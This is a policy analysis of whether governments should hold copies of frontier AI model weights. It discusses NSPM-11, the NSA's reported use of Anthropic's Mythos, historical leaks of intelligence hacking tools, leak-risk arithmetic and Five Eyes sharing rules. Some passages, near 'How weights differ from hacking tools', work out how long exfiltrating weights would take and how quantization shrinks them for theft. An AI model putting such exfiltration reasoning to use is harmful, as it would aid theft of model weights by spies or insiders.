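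Aschenbrenner relies heavily on a comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the comparison by asking which difficult step the United States could stop China from reproducing. Its author works at an AI startup where a few engineers took a few months to build effective "scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks. A secret that easy to rediscover would not justify a Manhattan Project. The objection is weaker against guarding the weights of a leading model, which cost far more to reproduce.

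### Defence and intelligence

The White House relies most on the claim that the state needs these models. Section 2(a) of NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), requires that staff be given the most advanced models "without delay." Section 4(a) gave agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that their staff would no longer have weaker AI than the public. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also argues that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adopting them.

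The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model shows what officials want such models for. According to a Financial Times report described in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic had placed about six engineers there to adapt the model and guide its use. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would help to break into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It is unclear whether the NSA has used the model in live operations or whether Anthropic's engineers would take part. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

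The defensive case is easier to check. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test mentioned earlier. Officials can repair such flaws before a foreign service uses them. According to TechSpot, Anthropic says its partners have used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. An agency without a comparable model would probably leave more weaknesses for its enemies to find.

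The NSA wanted Mythos enough to get around the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Mythos could run on older chips, so it was reportedly the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the arrangement.

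That deal also weakens the argument that agencies need unlimited access. The contract, which the two sides were still completing when it was reported, barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" wording that Anthropic had rejected. The White House reportedly wanted to use it as a template for other companies. An intelligence agency was apparently willing to accept a restriction similar to one the Pentagon had treated as unacceptable a few months earlier.

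*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) examines more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses including combat, logistics and military intelligence. All four contracts provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

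The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said the claim that labs are good at such forecasting was dubious. But if the Pentagon is right about the labs' expertise, it needs their continued cooperation, and having a copy of the weights would not give it that.

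Governments can also benefit from models they do not use. The AI companies whose findings prompted the NSA's encryption warning disclosed those findings to the government, CBS News reported, so officials could act without having the models.

### Accountability to voters

In his argument about accountability, Aschenbrenner says that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that society keeps the government's nuclear weapons in check through courts, laws, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, not by letting companies have their own. He trusts these institutions because they have lasted for centuries, whereas special governance arrangements at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was probably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman,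 who returned within days.

The White House makes a similar case that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Section 1 of NSPM-11 attributes public trust in the military to an unbroken chain of accountability from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission.

Some critics of military AI share part of this view. Khlaaf said it was worrying that private companies could make decisions in warfare that "are ultimately state obligations", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). She was also worried about the Pentagon using models with few or no safeguards, so her criticism of corporate power is not support for unrestricted government use.

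The main difficulty with the accountability argument is that voters cannot see much of what the government does with AI. The Intercept had to sue for the contracts, and officials blacked out large parts of them. One document defined OpenAI "Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely refuse a request. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation.

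OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with the company. Both claims may be true, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon provided the final text when asked. In OpenAI's later contract for classified networks, the section with the same heading is completely blacked out. Voters who wanted to hold the government accountable for its policy on refusals would not know what the policy was.

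Courts can sometimes hold a government accountable when secrecy prevents voters from doing so. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Judge Lin found "unlawful retaliation" against Anthropic, which supports Aschenbrenner's confidence in American institutions. But the case reached a judge because a private company had limits to defend and enough money to sue. If a government project absorbed all the labs, no private lab would be left to bring such a case.

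Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations have defended companies' right to set limits. They include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser. In a brief supporting Anthropic, they argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. They also warned that the ruling could reduce the government's access to advanced AI, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

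The officials do not want companies to command the military. Their argument is compatible with Aschenbrenner's view that an elected government should decide when to use force, because a supplier can refuse to sell a product for a particular use without making that decision. The two views seriously conflict only if one company has a capability that nobody else can supply, since its refusal would then work as a veto. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen with superintelligence, but in 2026 the Pentagon could choose among several companies.

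Another reason for caution is that, as he notes, Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the leaders of an AI project. But he also writes that the country will need government involvement "regardless of the Administration", and that position depends on checks such as Senate confirmation working under any president, including one who wants to use AI to stay in power.

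### Rival states and their labs

Some argue that American officials would be at a disadvantage if rival governments could use their own labs' models freely and Washington could not. In NSPM-11, the White House states that competitors are using AI for military and intelligence purposes with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Tim Kosiba of the NSA has said that Chinese companies gave Iran geospatial intelligence (information from satellite images and maps) to help it hit American bases, according to Breaking Defense's *'Hot competition'*. AFCEA reported that the NSA is using more flexible contracts to buy technology faster in response to the Chinese threat.

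Kosiba's example shows that he thinks Chinese companies help China's partners. It does not show that Chinese agencies hold the weights of private Chinese models, or what they may do with them. Those agencies could easily get many good models, because anyone can download an open one. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* put the best open models less than a year behind the frontier. American agencies can download them too, so any advantage for the Chinese agencies would have to come from private models better than the open ones.

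NSPM-11 also orders the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI technology that threatens the United States. Officials may already have secret evidence about Chinese access that would strengthen the argument. On the public evidence, rivalry is a good reason for American agencies to use models at least as capable as their rivals', but not to copy the rivals' arrangements, especially since the White House criticises those governments for their lack of restraint.

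### Security against foreign spies

Some Republicans and Democrats agree that labs need the state to protect them. Members of both parties sponsored the House bill for an NSA security guide. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members are appointed by congressional leaders of both parties, went further and recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year's research into how to run and secure such a project, cites the recommendation and claims that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab.

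Aschenbrenner argues in his Situational Awareness essay on security that stopping China's best spies "will only be possible with government help". He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably steal them if it made that its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft below 10%. This is one person's estimate, but RAND also expected labs to need help from the national security community to reach SL5.

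Aschenbrenner thinks the government can help with more than vetting, because only the government can threaten prison for leaking secrets and give data centres military-grade protection. He also wants the NSA or a similar body to keep attacking the labs' systems to find their weaknesses. But he thinks private companies can do much better even without this help, and points to trading firms that protect secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

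He concedes that the government's record on security is imperfect, and his list of successful spying operations includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. More recently, Mythos found flaws in classified systems, which is another reason to doubt government protection. The government could still be better than a startup at guarding a model.

A lab can also need the government's protection without having to give it the model. Soldiers could guard a data centre, and investigators could vet its staff, while the lab kept control of the servers.

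### From using a model to owning a copy

Each claim supports a different amount of access, and only some of them support giving an agency its own copy.

| Claim | Use of a model the lab runs | A restricted copy on a classified network | Unrestricted custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence need AI | Strong support | Support where a mission cannot rely on a connection to the lab | Support only if the agency must retrain the model itself |
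| Elected governments are more accountable | Supports lawful military use | No clear preference | Support only if courts and legislators can oversee the use |
| Rivals can use their labs' models | Supports access to comparable models | Little additional support | Little additional support |
| Labs need state protection | Does not require official use | A second copy adds a target | Could support a single government-guarded site |

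OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows that even classified work can be done without handing over a model's weights. The company described the deployment as cloud-only. OpenAI runs the safety systems and can update the filters that check the model's use. The agreement excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless they signed a new one. The Intercept (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", but she did not specify them.

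A restricted copy is easier to justify when a connection might fail or a company might withdraw its service. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 directs agencies to guard against such a cut-off. Doing so would protect commanders but take away the lab's most effective response to misuse.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic supports giving the government access to a model that refuses fewer requests. According to Steptoe, the judges accepted the Pentagon's concern that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. But a lab could make the changes itself and test the model with the military before delivery. Unrestricted custody of the model would let the Pentagon remove refusals that the lab had good reasons to keep.

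The White House comes closest to asking for custody of model weights in two less prominent parts of NSPM-11. Section 2(b) lets agencies customise AI internally or build their own when a commercial product is unsuitable. Customising a model extensively usually requires access to its weights. Section 4(f) orders agencies to set up exchanges of data and models across several secure networks. If officials exchange weights, each new copy could help another agency but also give foreign spies another place to steal them from. The memo does not explain how agencies should balance wider access against the risk of theft.

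Aschenbrenner's argument supports much greater state control, but only for models far more powerful than those of 2024. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much. Even for superintelligence, he expects private companies to keep a large role, which he describes as unusual for weapons of mass destruction. He points out that American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

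### The missing case for covert access

None of these supporters argues that a government should secretly steal a model from a domestic lab. Aschenbrenner expects an open national effort with a role for Congress, even if the labs join reluctantly. The security partnerships in NSPM-11 are voluntary, and the White House's order on pre-release testing explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, Defense One reported.

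An official could argue that Aschenbrenner's fear that a chief executive could overthrow the government justifies secretly monitoring a lab, because asking permission would warn the person under suspicion. But that argument supports an investigation, probably with a warrant, and investigators could look for evidence of a plot without taking the model.

Anyone defending covert copying would have to show that the agency urgently needed the model, that no other company could supply one, and that a lawful order would come too late. They would also have to explain why keeping the copy secret from the lab was worth losing its help, such as the work of the Anthropic engineers reportedly on site at the NSA to adapt Mythos.

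## How well have governments kept comparable secrets?

Some government secrets that resemble model weights have stayed hidden for decades, but the US government has lost powerful hacking tools to thieves and insiders. The CIA took a year to notice one of those losses.

This record matters because a government copy of a model gives foreign spies a second place to steal it from. Most of the cases concern material that agencies or their suppliers held lawfully, so they apply best to a copy that a lab hands over by agreement. A copy that officials won in a legal fight would probably be stored on the same kind of network. A covert copy would be harder to protect, because the lab could not inspect the site and would not know to prepare for a leak.

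### Hacking tools that got out

The closest comparison is with exploits, pieces of code that use a software flaw to break into a computer. Like weights, exploits are files that work for anyone who has a copy. The most valuable are zero-days, which rely on flaws the software's maker does not know about.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. The following April it released EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had known about for years. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017) that the NSA had warned Microsoft months before the release, but many organisations had not installed the patch.

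In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool, to lock the files on more than 300,000 computers and demand a ransom. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The victims included hospitals in Britain, one of the NSA's closest partners. A month later Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage, according to a White House assessment. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, so EternalBlue was only part of the cause.

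The US government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016) reported that investigators first focused on a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left them on a remote computer. CyberScoop's *Shadow Brokers investigation is focusing on former NSA insider* reported that they later turned to a former insider. After 15 months, officials still did not know whether they were dealing with a hacker, an insider or both, according to a press report summarised in GigaLaw's *NSA Still Evaluating Impact of Hacking by 'Shadow Brokers'* (2017). Without knowing the cause, the NSA could not be confident that it had stopped the leak.

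The CIA's loss is better documented. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing material about the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen at least 180 gigabytes, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, in the spring of 2016. The range is wide because the CIA did not properly monitor activity on the network that held the data. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

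The task force found that staff shared administrator passwords, that the network had no effective controls on removable drives, and that users could access old data indefinitely. The network had still passed its security accreditation and met all of the CIA's requirements at the time. Accreditation is therefore not proof that an agency would notice someone copying a lab's model.

The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force admitted that if the thief had secretly given the data to a hostile state, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss", and that the same was true of most data on the CIA's operational systems. Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* quotes a Washington Post report that the leak forced the CIA to shut down some intelligence operations.

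### People with permission to be there

GigaLaw recounts that Snowden, an NSA contractor, fled in 2013 with four laptops of classified material. His documents exposed the agency's surveillance programmes, and Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records two years later. He took a large number of secret files from an agency that specialises in protecting networks, though many people think he did the right thing. According to Schneier, the NSA knew what Snowden could have taken but not what he did take, and had the same problem with the Shadow Brokers.

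Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he became general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes countries. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. His written contracts with the broker included extra payments for technical support. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

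Isolating computers from the internet did not stop him. The Palm Bayer, a local newsletter, reports in *Sold to Russia* that prosecutors said he had "full access" to Trenchant's secure networks in Washington and Sydney, including the isolated machines.

The company was also slow to suspect him. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had obtained some of its tools, and the company had Williams oversee its internal investigation. It fired one of his subordinates, and he went on stealing, even while meeting with FBI agents. The journalist Kim Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* gives these details and reports that a court later ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million, rather than the $35 million prosecutors wanted.

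When the US Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, it said the firm had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user" (Nextgov, *Treasury sanctions Russian firm*, 2026). The sentencing judge noted that Williams acknowledged harming the US and Australian intelligence communities. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified government ones, and that prosecutors had no evidence Williams knew the broker would resell them to a government.

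The lawyer had a point about who was responsible for the tools. Trenchant is a private company, so the case is as much a warning about private custody as government custody. But governments rely heavily on contractors. If an agency ran a model on its own network, some of the people with the most access would probably work for a company like L3Harris.

A second set of iPhone hacking tools became public in 2026, and its origin is less certain. Google's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that could break into iPhones running software released between 2019 and 2023. In February 2025 Google's researchers caught a customer of a surveillance company using parts of it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. The kit compromised thousands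 of iPhones, according to Underhill's *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones* (2026).

Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. L3Harris did not respond to the reporters. Help Net Security's *Coruna* (2026) reported that iVerify, a phone security company, had found similarities between Coruna and earlier tools from hackers affiliated with the US government.

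Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, relayed speculation that Coruna leaked through Williams. But the Department of Justice has not said which exploits he sold, and Google's researchers could not determine how the kit passed between groups. If the former employees are right, a tool built for Western spies reached both a rival state and ordinary criminals within a year of its first known use.

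### Break-ins through contractors and suppliers

Outsiders have also broken into government systems, often through a company that the government trusted. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which managed federal employment records, discovered that hackers had used a contractor's login to steal the background investigation files of about 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China for the theft, which also included millions of fingerprints.

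Although the OPM breach exposed no weapons, it shows a risk of government vetting. If the government vetted a lab's researchers, it would keep their answers in files like those China stole, and foreign recruiters could use stolen answers to choose whom to approach.

In the SolarWinds attack, Russia's foreign intelligence service tampered with an update to software that organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed it in 2020, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They went unnoticed for months, until a private security firm, FireEye, investigated a theft of its own tools. The agencies included the Energy Department, which oversees Los Alamos, where a copy of OpenAI's o3 now runs. The department said the intruders had reached only its business networks.

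### Secrets that stayed secret

The SolarWinds breach is part of the case for trusting classified networks. Officials reported no sign that the hackers had reached any classified system, although they had months to try. There is also no public evidence that anyone has stolen o3 from Los Alamos, though the model has been there for little more than a year and a hostile state would not have taken great risks to get it.

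Some governments have also kept large secrets for decades. The United States set up the National Reconnaissance Office in 1961 to run its spy satellites and did not admit it existed until 1992. Thousands of people worked on breaking German codes at Bletchley Park in Britain during the Second World War, and the public did not learn the details until the 1970s. The CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, which made encryption devices, for decades before journalists proved it, although some customers had suspicions.

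A secret kept from the public can still reach an enemy. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley, passed decoded German messages to Moscow during the war. Soviet spies also obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it. An AI lab mainly needs to keep its weights from rival states, and a state that obtained them would have strong reasons to hide it.

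Intruders have breached classified networks too. In 2008 a malicious program spread through the Pentagon's classified and unclassified systems after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop. Mythos's reported success against classified systems in 2026 suggests that such systems still had serious weaknesses.

These examples can't give a yearly rate of leaks, because nobody outside the agencies knows how many secrets they hold. Secrets that stay safe usually get no publicity, so a list of famous breaches makes governments look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Thefts that never become public make them look better. Vault 7 became famous because the thief gave the files to a publisher, and the CIA's investigators thought the agency might have missed the theft if it had been ordinary espionage.

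It is also unclear whether government agencies do worse than the labs at keeping secrets. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and a Google engineer copied confidential files for about a year. The agencies have more experience dealing with foreign spies than the labs do, but they also hold more secrets that those spies want.

### How weights differ from hacking tools

Model weights should be easier to guard than exploits in one respect, because they are much bigger. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and will grow, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The complete WannaCry program was under four megabytes, so a thief could send it over a slow 1-megabit-per-second connection in about half a minute.

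A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. An agency that limited every connection out of the building to the slower speed, and watched for long transfers, would have months to catch the thief.

The CIA's experience partly supports this. The task force concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the CIA's tools. One reason it gave was that the folder, at several terabytes, was harder to export. The folder was also better protected, so its size may not have been the deciding factor.

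Size is much less of an obstacle to someone who can carry a disk out of the building. The upper estimate for the Vault 7 theft, 34 terabytes, is as much data as 17 copies of a two-terabyte model. In 2016 the FBI searched the home of Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, and found about 50 terabytes of data he had collected over two decades, though not all of it was classified. The authorised delivery of o3's weights to Los Alamos reportedly fitted into briefcases.

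A thief can also shrink a model. If the two-terabyte file stored each weight in 16 bits, rounding the weights to 4 bits would cut it to half a terabyte. The copy would perform slightly worse, but the slow transfer would take about 46 days instead of 185.

Weights have another advantage over exploits in that an agency can use a model for years without its weights leaving the server. To use an exploit, the agency has to send it to the target's computer, where somebody may catch it. Google's researchers, for example, collected Coruna from the websites that were attacking people's phones.

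Far fewer people need to handle model weights than exploit code, because programmers have to read the exploits they write. According to RAND, most uses of a model don't require full read access to its weights, so a lab can put them behind an interface that resists copying. An agency could do the same if its staff only wanted answers from the model. But retraining the model, or moving it between several classified networks, would give more people access to the files.

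However, a leak of model weights is harder to remedy than a leak of exploits. Software companies can fix the flaws that exploits depend on, as Microsoft did for EternalBlue and Apple did for Coruna, which no longer works against the latest iPhone software. A lab could not disable a stolen model with an update. The model would lose value only as better ones appeared, and the thief could improve it in the meantime.

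A government that had covertly taken a lab's weights would find it especially hard to warn the lab if the government's copy leaked. The NSA could warn Microsoft about EternalBlue without admitting how it had lost the tool, but an agency warning a lab that a hostile state had the lab's model would have to explain why the agency had a copy. It might say nothing, and the lab would go on planning as if the model were secure.

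Buying an insider would probably cost more as well. Operation Zero has offered $20 million for tools that break into iPhones and Android phones, according to The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026). The Treasury said the firm has also tried to develop ways to extract data that people type into AI applications. A state that wanted to avoid the cost of training a frontier model could afford to offer much more than $20 million for the weights, though it would also need the chips to run them.

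Known leaks of models are the most direct evidence about the risk of extra copies. RAND gives two examples, a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta sent its model to approved outside researchers, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. In both cases the weights seem to have leaked through someone the developer had given a copy to. Neither company guarded its model as closely as a lab would now guard a dangerous one, and a classified network should be safer than a university or an ordinary business.

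### Does a second copy make a leak more likely?

A lab that gives an agency a copy of its weights creates a second site from which they could be stolen. But the total risk of theft could still fall if the agency also helps secure the lab. A worked example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose that a lab has a 5% chance of leaking its model's weights in any given year, that an agency holding a copy has a 2% chance, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that neither leaks is 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%. The agency's copy therefore raises the yearly chance of at least one leak from 5% to 6.9%, even though the agency is more careful than the lab.

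Suppose the agency's help cuts the lab's own risk from 5% to 2%. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%, which is lower than the 5% the lab faced alone.

| Arrangement | Lab's yearly risk | Agency's yearly risk | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab alone | 5% | No copy | 5% | 23% |
| Agency copy, no help | 5% | 2% | 6.9% | 30% |
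| Agency copy and help | 2% | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| Help, no agency copy | 2% | No copy | 2% | 10% |

With these numbers, the help has to reduce the lab's own risk to about 3.1% to offset the risk from the extra copy. More copies would require a larger reduction. If three agencies each held a copy with a 2% risk and the lab's security did not improve, the yearly chance of a leak would be about 10.6%.

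The real risks would not be independent. The lab and the agency might both install the same tampered software, as many organisations did in the SolarWinds attack. If every leak at the agency happened in the same year as a leak at the lab, the chance of losing the model in a given year would stay at 5%. If leaks never coincided, it would be 7%. An extra copy can therefore add less risk than in the example, but it cannot by itself reduce the risk. It may add more if moving the weights to the agency, or connecting its staff to the lab, makes the lab's own systems easier to attack.

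The last row of the table has the lowest risk, and a lab can usually get the government's help without giving it a copy of the weights. None of the security services that NSPM-11 lists requires them. The FBI also investigated the Google engineer who copied files, and the hidden recorder in OpenAI's conference room, without needing either company's models.

An agency could make its help conditional on getting a copy of the model. A lab that believed the numbers above would then have to choose between a 5% risk alone and a 4% risk with the agency. It might accept the condition to lower the risk, but it would also be giving officials the means to misuse the model. NSPM-11 does not set that condition for its security partnerships.

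A government could also offer to keep the only copy at a site it guards. In the example, that would reduce the yearly risk to 2%, the same as if it helped the lab without holding a copy. A commercial lab could hardly agree to this for a model it was selling, because it needs working copies in its own data centres to serve customers. The arrangement would make more sense for a model the lab had decided not to release.

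An agency may still be justified in keeping its own copy of the model for missions that can't depend on a connection to the lab. But officials can't defend that copy as protection against foreign spies unless they show that the protection requires the agency to have it.

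## Can access or insiders pass from one friendly service to another?

If an American agency holds a copy of a model, its partners abroad might want one too. The Five Eyes countries share intercepted communications and the methods for getting them by default, but this arrangement doesn't cover weights that a lab supplies under contract. There is no public record of one government passing a lab's weights to another. People and the results of using a model cross borders much more easily than weights do.

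Sharing is lawful if the lab's contract allows it. If an agency passes on a copy without permission, the access is covert until the lab finds out, and contested if the lab then objects. An ally that recruits a lab's employee is seeking covert access.

### What the Five Eyes share by default

The alliance grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. The United States and Britain signed the UKUSA agreement on 5 March 1946, and over the next ten years they added appendices covering Australia, Canada and New Zealand, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*.

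The published text is old. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a declassified file, includes a revision that NSA and GCHQ staff agreed informally in October 1956. Under it, each side gives the other its intercepted messages, finished intelligence and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". A party needs its partner's agreement to hold back a product, but to hold back a method it only has to notify the partner and describe what it is keeping.

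Under the 1956 text, liaison officers normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the partner's agency that produced communications intelligence, except where those parts held material outside the exchange. The two directors could also place specialists in each other's agencies.

Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) describes a lawsuit that led to the release of some later documents but not the current agreement. The 1956 text shows what the founders intended, but outsiders still have to guess how the partners treat modern software.

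The partners also kept the option of spying on each other. *Collection, Processing and Dissemination of Allied Communications*, an NSA text that Edward Snowden leaked and The Guardian published in 2013, describes a common understanding that Britain and the United States will not target each other's citizens. It adds that each "reserved the right" to do so alone when its national interest required it. The NSA marked that paragraph as closed to foreigners, including its British partners.

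An ally that spied on an American lab could send the NSA what it found through ordinary intelligence sharing. Executive Order 12333, which governs American intelligence agencies, forbids them to ask others to do what the order bars them from doing themselves. But the NSA might not need to ask under a system that delivers material without request. There is no public evidence that this has happened to an AI lab.

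### Who controls what an ally receives

American agencies limit sharing by marking each document. NOFORN bars release to foreign nationals, while REL TO lists the countries that may receive the material. ORCON, short for originator controlled, means recipients generally need permission from the agency that produced the information before passing it on, according to ODNI's (2021) marking manual.

Even permanent residents of the United States may not see material marked NOFORN, according to DoD's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*. If an agency adapted a model with a lab's help and gave that version this marking, many of the lab's own researchers could no longer work on it.

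The third-party rule protects information after it has crossed a border. In a 1961 US–UK security agreement obtained by Privacy International, each government promises not to pass the other's classified information to a third government without approval. Each must also protect the information to a similar standard, use it only for the stated purpose and respect private rights such as trade secrets. The promise to respect private rights comes closest to protecting a lab, but the governments made it to each other, so a company would probably struggle to enforce it in court.

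Privacy International points out that governments have also used the rule to keep shared material from their own oversight bodies. If Britain received a model under this rule, a parliamentary committee might not be able to examine how officials were using the model.

American policy on giving intelligence to foreigners distinguishes "disclosure" from "release." In ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, disclosure means showing a foreign official something without leaving a copy, and release means letting the foreign government keep a copy. Letting an ally send questions to a model resembles disclosure, and handing over weights would be release.

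The directive dates from March 2013 and became public in 2015 (Aftergood, 2015, *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence*). It lets an authorised official release newer intelligence without asking the agency that produced it, unless the intelligence carries a restrictive marking. Under ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, officials should look for a benefit to the United States, such as comparable information in return. They should also normally be confident that the recipient will guard the material and not pass it on. In exceptional cases, they may release it to a partner whose safeguards are probably inadequate if the expected benefit outweighs the likely damage.

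In all these rules the originator is an agency, so a lab that wants a say over foreign partners has to get it from its contract.

### Would model weights travel this way?

The UKUSA text covers only communications intelligence, so it does not oblige the NSA to give GCHQ copies of software it buys, including AI models it licenses from companies.

A model that the NSA has retrained for its own work is a harder case. The 1956 definition of technical material includes equipment "used in or designed for" communications intelligence. GCHQ could argue that a version of Mythos adapted for breaking into foreign networks fits that description. The NSA could reply that the underlying model still belongs to Anthropic. The drafters foresaw that shared equipment might have a private owner, and wrote that one agency's right to use a device royalty-free did not excuse its partner from paying royalties.

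Retraining could also make a model harder to share. ODNI's criteria forbid releasing another government's intelligence without that government's consent. Officials can't reliably remove one source from a trained model the way they can cut a restricted paragraph from a report, so a few documents from a reluctant partner could block release of the whole model.

To share a model's weights lawfully with an ally, the American agency would first need its own copy, which a hosted service doesn't provide. It would also need the lab's permission, an official decision to release the model, and a partner with the chips to run it. The contract might already grant the lab's permission. Under a standard American defence clause, the government can use software developed partly with its money for "government purposes", which include transfers to foreign governments. Ordinary commercial software usually comes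 under the seller's own licence, and prototype contracts can set different terms. A lab that lets the Pentagon pay for a specialised version should know which terms apply.

An ally can get much of the benefit of a model without having a copy of it. The NSA could use the model to find a software flaw and tell GCHQ about it, or put GCHQ's question to the model and send back the answer. Limits in the lab's contract with the NSA might not bind a partner that receives only the results.

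| What an ally might receive | Shared by default under UKUSA? | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Communications intelligence produced with a model's help | Yes | The producing agency, with its partner's agreement |
| A flaw the model found in a foreign network | Probably, as a method | The agency, if it notifies its partner |
| Results of government safety tests | No, separate arrangements apply | The testing body, within its terms with the lab |
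| Use of a model the lab hosts | No | The lab |
| Weights as the lab supplied them | No | The lab through its licence, and officials who approve foreign releases |
| Weights the agency has retrained | Unclear | The agency, and the lab if its contract covers altered versions |

The publicly known sharing between allies concerns findings. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) reported that the American and British AI safety institutes, now CAISI and UK AISI, had agreed to work together and were testing models from three leading companies before release. It called for a wider coalition of allies to assess AI threats and build defences, with government institutions that use the companies' work while protecting the companies' intellectual property. In June 2026 the Five Eyes warned that frontier AI could speed up cyberattacks and cyber defence, as DiMolfetta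 reported. That month Washington was also limiting foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, which suggests it was not about to give an ally the weights.

### Model exchanges among American agencies

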